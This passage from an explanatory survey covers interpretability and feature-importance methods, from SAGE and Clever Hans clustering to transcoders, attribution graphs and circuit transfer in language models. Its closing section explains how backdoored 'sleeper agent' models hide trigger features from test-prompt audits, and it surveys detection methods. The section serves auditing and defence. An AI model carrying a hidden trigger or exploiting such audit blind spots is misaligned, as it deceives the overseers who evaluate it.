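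Correlated features are a problem for SAGE, as they are for Shapley values of single predictions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that SAGE can assign importance to a feature the model never uses because it is correlated with one that matters. Covert and colleagues' software avoids this by drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones. But then a feature such as race can score zero in a model that relies on postcodes, even if race and postcode are closely linked.

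A high SAGE score does not mean that a static mask should include the feature. Two exact copies of a useful feature can both score well, although a retrained model needs only one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes using such scores for selection as "a separate modelling decision" and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

### Showing every effect

The simplest way to keep the variation is to plot every Shapley value as a dot, as Lundberg and colleagues did for mortality risk. Such a plot clearly distinguishes A from B above, because A has many dots at zero and a few far away, while all of B's dots are close to zero.

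A few numbers can replace the plot, but some can miss rare effects. The 95th percentile of A's effect sizes is zero, because only 1 percent of inputs show any effect. A safer number is the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, this share is 1 percent for A and zero for B.

Neither the plot nor the numbers show why a feature matters for some inputs. A reader can colour the dots by the value of a second feature, but has to guess which feature to use, and patterns are hard to see when several features interact. With hundreds of features, there are also too many plots to study.

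### Regions with similar effects

Regional methods look for the conditions under which a feature's effect changes. GADGET, the method presented in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023), starts with a feature's effect on the prediction for each input, such as the individual curves described earlier. It splits the data on the value of another feature so that the effects within each part are as similar as possible, then splits the parts again. It returns a short list of regions, each defined by a rule, with one average curve per feature in each region.

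In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days. A single average curve hides this difference, but splitting on "working day" gives two curves that fit their own inputs much better. For the multiplexer, splitting on c separates the inputs that use x1 from those that use x2.

Searching one split at a time can miss a dependence on two features together. In the counterexample by Sutera and colleagues, no single split separates the inputs on which X1 matters from the rest, so the search may stop before it tries two splits. The search can also easily overlook a region that covers 1 percent of the data, because separating it barely improves the average fit.

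Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, build regions from losses instead of curves, partly because Shapley values can credit features from a branch the model didn't use, as happens with x2 when c is 0. Their method, R-LOCO, works as follows:

1. Train one model on all the features and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every input, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
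3. Cluster the inputs by these lists of losses.
4. Give each input the average losses of its cluster as its explanation.

With squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average has a loss of 1, the multiplexer gives four clusters. When c is 0, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores exactly 0. These scores swap when c is 1. The switch c scores 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they agree.

R-LOCO places a new input in a cluster by its distance from the cluster's members in the original features. This can fail if the distance is the number of features that differ. An input with c = 0 is then equally far from both clusters with c = 0, so the method can't determine whether c mattered. Straight-line distance avoids the tie in this example. R-LOCO also gives two identical features a score of zero for every input, because the model predicts just as well when retrained without one of them.

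### Clustering explanations

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used clustering to look for shortcuts in image classifiers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, starts with a heatmap for each image showing how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. A program shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, links each one to those that resemble it, and searches for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. A person then examines the groups and decides what each one means.

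The analysis found four strategies that the classifier used to label photographs "horse". One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a caption giving the photo's source, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photos had this caption. When Lapuschkin and colleagues added it to a photo of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse", which confirms that the caption influenced the model, as the heatmaps had suggested.

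The caption appears in two groups because the heatmaps show where the relevant pixels are, and the caption's position in the resized image depends on the photo's shape. Clustering can therefore split one strategy into two groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends the method to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. The method can also miss a shortcut that affects only a handful of images, because they may never form a group, or one that affects every image, because there is no contrasting group.

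Lundberg and colleagues clustered people in the mortality data by their Shapley values, which grouped those with similar risks for similar reasons. This avoids comparing kilograms with years, because every Shapley value is in the units of the model's output. But the signs of the Shapley values can affect the clusters more than which branch the model uses. In the multiplexer with equally likely inputs, the Shapley values of c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0 are 0.71 away from those of c = 1, x1 = 0, x2 = 1, which has the same output but uses the other branch. They are 0.94 away from those of c = 0, x1 = 0, x2 = 1, which uses the same branch but has the opposite output. Clustering by absolute values instead would put the two inputs with c = 0 together.

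### A few masks for the whole dataset

*Groupwise selection* allows K masks, while static selection allows one and fully dynamic selection allows up to 2^d. *Group-wise Feature Selection for Supervised Learning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues) describes two ways to find the K masks. One trains INVASE and clusters its masks into K groups. The other trains K masks together with a network that assigns each input to one of them. Both methods produce a list of K masks that is short enough to read and a rule for choosing among them.

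Two masks are enough for the two-way multiplexer. With 16 data bits and four switch bits, a single mask must keep all 20 features. Four masks must each keep the four switch bits and at least four data bits, so at least eight features in total, while 16 masks can keep five each. The user must choose the number of masks, K, in advance, and if K is too small, unrelated cases have to share a mask.

Xiao and colleagues tested both methods with K = 2 on artificial tasks like those used for INVASE, where X11 determines which of two rules applies. On a scale where 1 means the groups match the true ones perfectly, the direct method scored between 0.91 and 0.96, and clustering INVASE's masks scored between 0.83 and 0.93. The two methods' predictions were almost equally accurate.

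On one task, however, the direct method gave X11, the switch between the two rules, weights of only 0.02 and 0.05 in the two masks, while every feature used by a rule had a weight of at least 0.99 in that rule's mask. Someone who read only the masks would learn that there were two kinds of input but not what distinguished them. Jethani and colleagues described the same omission in explanations of single inputs, and here it occurs in the summary of the whole model. Reporting which features determine the choice of mask would supply the missing information.

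### How many inputs to check

All these summaries depend on the inputs they start from. If a fraction p of inputs show some behaviour, the chance that n independent random inputs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to reach 95 percent, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
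|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The horse classifier's caption was in the first row, so a person reading heatmaps of random horse photos would probably find it within 14 photos. Reading 3 million explanations at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

One example is rarely enough to establish a pattern. For a 95 percent chance of at least ten examples of a 1-in-100 behaviour, an auditor needs about 1,570 inputs. Auditors can also miss a behaviour when it appears. If they recognise it only half the time, the number of inputs needed for a 95 percent chance of noticing it at least once doubles from 299 to 598. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand, but only the clustering revealed that a neural network used the artificial padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes.

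An auditor who suspects a particular cause can do much better by choosing inputs deliberately. In the multiplexer, collecting 100 inputs with c = 1 shows what x2 does, even if such inputs are rare in the data. This doesn't help with causes that nobody has thought of, or with inputs that appear only after deployment.

### Agreement and use in practice

A global ranking agrees better with explanations of single inputs when relevance changes less often between inputs. If c = 1 on 1 percent of the multiplexer's inputs, x1 ranks first overall and has the largest Shapley value on 99 percent of inputs. If c is 0 and 1 equally often, then whichever feature is ranked first, another feature is more relevant on at least half of the inputs.

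In *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, Wojtas and Chen warn that local explanations are often inconsistent with global ones, so adding them up may not give a valid ranking. Their tests offer some support, since ranking features by average gradient did not reliably find all the relevant features on two of three artificial tasks, one of which resembled XOR. A random forest's importance scores succeeded on all three.

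Research from 2025 and 2026 deals more with why explanations disagree than with how often global and local rankings do. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreements to interactions and correlated features. In one of their examples, the effect of X1 cancels out across values of X2, as it did in the function x1 · x2. A method that averages over X2 therefore gives X1 an effect of zero, while a method that keeps the interaction gives it a nonzero effect. Within regions where X2 is fixed, the two methods agree. But the researchers deliberately exclude comparisons between local and global methods from their definition of disagreement, because they consider the two to describe different things.

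There is even less evidence on which form helps people audit a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that single heatmaps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. The aeroplane case supports clustering as a second check, and the operating-room case supports breaking down the loss by feature. But in both cases the researchers used their own tools, and in the operating-room case they had also planted the fault. A fairer test would be to hide shortcuts of known frequency in several models, give each group of auditors a ranking, a plot of all the effects or a set of clusters, and count how many shortcuts each group finds.

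## Does the relevance of a language model's internal parts also depend on the prompt?

The features discussed so far have been inputs (words, pixels or table columns). The relevance of a model's internal parts can also depend on the input. A part of a language model may have no effect on the output for many prompts but determine it for another.

A language model receives a prompt as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to the values in that list. An *attention head* adds information copied from earlier tokens. An *MLP*, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token's list separately, using thousands of units called *neurons*.

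A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train extra networks to split a layer's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs the activity from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit is an internal feature, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames. A *transcoder* is also sparse, but it is trained to compute an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

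The relevance of a model's internal parts can also be measured statically or dynamically. The static measures are the weights, which stay the same after training, and the average effect of *ablation*, which is how much worse the model does over a dataset when a part is switched off. The dynamic measures are a part's activation on one token and its attribution on one prompt, which is an estimate of how much the part contributed to that output. Unlike the weights, the average ablation effect depends on which prompts are in the dataset.

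### A fixed strength times a changing activation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that transcoders separate the static part of a connection from the dynamic part. If i is an internal feature in one layer and j is an internal feature in a later layer, the direct contribution of i to j on a given token is

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

Here z_i is the activation of i on this token, d_i is the vector that i adds to the residual stream when it is active, and e_j is the pattern in the residual stream that j responds to. The product d_i · e_j depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

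Suppose d_i is (1, 0.5) and e_j is (0.6, 0.4). The fixed strength is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If i has an activation of 5, it contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4 to j. If i is inactive, it contributes 0, although the strength is still 0.8. Since j becomes active only if its total input is high enough, a contribution of 4 may have no effect when other contributions are strongly negative.

This split isn't possible in an ordinary MLP, because the path from i to j runs through many neurons, and how steeply each one responds depends on its other inputs. The strength of the connection therefore changes with the prompt, just as the gradients of any nonlinear model change with its input.

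The fixed part can be informative by itself. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one internal feature's pattern by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 Small. The highest scores went to name endings such as "owsky" and "chenko", so they could tell without running the model on any text that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind test, they used fixed strengths and activations, without looking at the prompts, to guess that another feature responded to semicolons in academic citations. The hidden examples confirmed this.

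The split is exact for the transcoders, but a transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as accurate as sparse autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later release for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, in which transcoders did worse in all six layers tested.

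### Why attention complicates the split

When i affects a later token through an attention head, its contribution has a third factor:

activation × attention weight × fixed strength

The attention weight determines how much the head copies from one token to another. It depends on both tokens and on the earlier tokens that compete for the head's attention. If an internal feature has an activation of 5 and a fixed strength of 0.8, its contribution is 3.6 when the attention weight is 0.9 and 0.04 when it is 0.01. The same feature, equally active, can therefore matter a lot on one prompt and hardly at all on another.

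Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, so their method doesn't explain why a head copied from one token and not another. Suppose a head implements the multiplexer by copying from x1 when c is 0 and from x2 when c is 1. When c is 0, their method gives all the credit to x1 and none to c, the switch. The masks of jointly trained selectors also left out the switch.

### A graph for one prompt

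Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. Their *attribution graph* shows how internal features led from one prompt to one output token. They build it as follows:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each internal feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
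2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the scaling factors it uses to normalise the residual stream. They hold these fixed.
3. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term wherever its output differs from the original.
4. They draw a node for each active internal feature, each token, each error term and each likely output. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times the strength of its connection to the target, including paths through the fixed attention.
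5. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
6. They change some internal features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

After step 3, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder missed. The match therefore isn't evidence that the transcoder is right. Without the error terms, a substitute using the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases.

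The graph for "36+59=" has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the internal features for a final 6 changed Claude's answer from 95 to 98. The last digit became the one for 9 + 9 while the tens digit stayed the same, which confirms that the two paths are at least partly separate.

Because attention is held fixed, some graphs explain almost nothing. One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". Claude completes it with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that Claude copied it because it followed "Aunt" the first time.

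A graph also shows only active internal features, but inactive ones can matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that internal features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Claude invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why a "can't answer" feature was inactive, which requires guessing which of the millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

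### From one prompt to many

Ameisen and colleagues compare their substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. As a simple example of how hard it is to generalise from one graph, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for an internal feature active on all of them. They found none, even though the output was the same each time. They usually group related internal features by hand to deal with this, which they say makes it difficult to study how well a mechanism carries over to other prompts.

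The fixed strengths don't depend on a prompt, but they don't reliably show which connections affect an output. Each internal feature is connected to nearly every later one, including many that are never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues use the term *interference* for connections between features that are never active together. These connections can be strong, but they never affect an output. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of an internal feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

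To filter out interference, they multiplied each strength by a measure of how active the two internal features are together:

score = strength × E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]

The activations of the source and target are a_i and a_j, and E is the average over a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is more active. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the score now depends on the dataset as well as the weights, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects to this.

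It also hides rare connections. Suppose the target is equally active on 100 tokens, while the source has an activation of 5 on one of them and 0 on the other 99. With a strength of 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, although the source contributed 4 on that one token. If one internal feature always turns another off, the two are never active together and the score is zero.

Fixed strengths were much easier to interpret when the researchers studied a narrow task. They ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the internal features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for "6 + 9" promoted answers ending in 5. This worked because they could run every possible case, which they couldn't do for ordinary text.

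*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a more static approach and interprets one weight at a time in models where most weights are zero. It doesn't start from a chosen behaviour, so it can also describe weights that aren't part of any known mechanism.

### Does a circuit hold on other prompts?

A *circuit* is a small set of parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits statically. They collect prompts for a task, score every connection on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. They then check the circuit's *faithfulness* by disabling everything else. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every part disabled.

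Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuit discovery on prompts that need different mechanisms. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then mixed the two sets of prompts and looked for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the 0.60 that the entity binding circuit scored on its own task.

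Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15 percent came only from the addition circuit and 55 percent only from the entity binding circuit. The mixed circuit therefore hides a difference between prompts, as the static mask (1, 1, 1) does for the multiplexer. A researcher who saw only the high scores might miss this difference and conclude that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same variation within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and tested it on 200 others. The table shows how often the circuits for two variants also worked on each other's prompts, across three models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

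| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that one task, and the differences between tasks are more informative. Sequence completion seems to use much the same mechanism in every variant, while naming the recipient often doesn't. In one entity binding test, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

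Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other or the two may overlap. Much as Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual attribution scores before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about the mechanisms, not as proof.

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. A standard method finds noticeably different circuits from such samples, so the paper presents a new one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings of the search reduced a circuit's overlap with the typical circuit for the same task to 0.086, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Rai and colleagues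 allowed for chance differences between test prompts when they counted failures, but not for differences in which circuit the search happened to find.

### Large parts recur, small parts don't

Whether a circuit recurs from prompt to prompt also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs with circuits made of single neurons, using six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10 percent of parts with the highest attribution. They measured what fraction of the parts in each prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

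They also tested whether circuits were specific to a task. The last column shows how much further accuracy fell when they ablated a task's own circuit than when they ablated another task's circuit.

| Kind of part | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

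The same attention heads and MLPs matter across prompts largely because the model needs them for every task. Ablating the circuit for an unrelated task did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but the set that matters changes from prompt to prompt. In the one model tested, sparse autoencoder features recurred across prompts only slightly more often than neurons.

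The circuits also depended heavily on the search method. For heads and MLPs, circuits found by two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Both methods showed the contrast between large and small parts, so that contrast is more reliable than any single circuit.

Other work finds that some internal features recur across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts for each concept. The resulting graphs differed in their peripheral features, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

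Whether a circuit recurs can also help predict mistakes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared arithmetic problems written in digits with the same kind of problems written in words. When the circuit for digits wasn't active on the verbal version, the model almost always failed to carry its ability over, though it could also fail when the circuit was active.

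### One head, different signals

An attention head that is in the circuit for every prompt may still receive different information each time. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, including what causes each head to attend to a particular token. This provides some of the information that attribution graphs omit.

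The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the giver or the recipient was named first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed many groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

The two groups in GPT-2 share a head that copies the correct name to the output. If the recipient is the second person mentioned, this head receives a signal that marks the name as the second item in a pair. If the recipient comes first, that signal wouldn't work, and the head receives more general signals about repeated structure. An average over all the prompts would correctly show that the head is important but hide that it finds the name in two different ways.

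In another experiment, the prompts were in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and circuits for more closely related languages were more alike. Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive because it rests on only six pairs of languages. They also had a language model write and grade descriptions of the signals. In the largest model tested for this, only 31 percent of the signals passed their test of interpretability.

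Larger models may share more of their internal features between languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion shared in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model.

### Hidden triggers

The hardest case for any measure based on test prompts is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers have built *sleeper agents*, models with backdoors, to study the problem. One kind behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that these models pass standard safety evaluations.

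Suppose an internal feature detects the trigger and is connected, with a fixed strength of 0.8, to another feature that starts the harmful behaviour. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the first feature's activation is zero on all of them. Ablating it changes nothing, its average attribution is zero, and it doesn't appear in any attribution graph. On a prompt with the trigger, its activation might be 5, and it would then contribute 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the second feature. The average of zero is correct for the test prompts, but testers can't infer from it what the feature does on prompts they didn't try. Drawing more random prompts helps little, because someone who plants a trigger can choose one that almost never occurs by chance.

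Of these measures, only the weights still show the connection, which has a strength of 0.8 whether or not the trigger appears. But on test prompts alone, the connection looks just like interference, because both link internal features that are never active together. Filtering by joint activity makes fixed weights readable, but it would remove both, including the connection an auditor most needs to find.

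Current detection methods try not to wait for the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes earlier work with *linear probes*, which compute a score from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish prompts likely to set off a sleeper agent from other prompts, even though they were fitted on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The review notes that the probes detect such prompts but don't explain the mechanism. They also score prompts as they arrive, so low scores on a set of test prompts wouldn't show that the model has no trigger.

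*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead searches for the trigger's topic. For one sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker for deployment, the method's top results were phrases about being deployed. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so an auditor would have a strong lead but would still need to find the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for evidence in the weights from *fine-tuning*, the additional training that can plant a backdoor.

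*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism. If they do, a detector built from known backdoors might also catch unknown ones. According to the paper, some methods can already recover hidden triggers just by running a model, but triggers without a fixed form remain difficult to detect.
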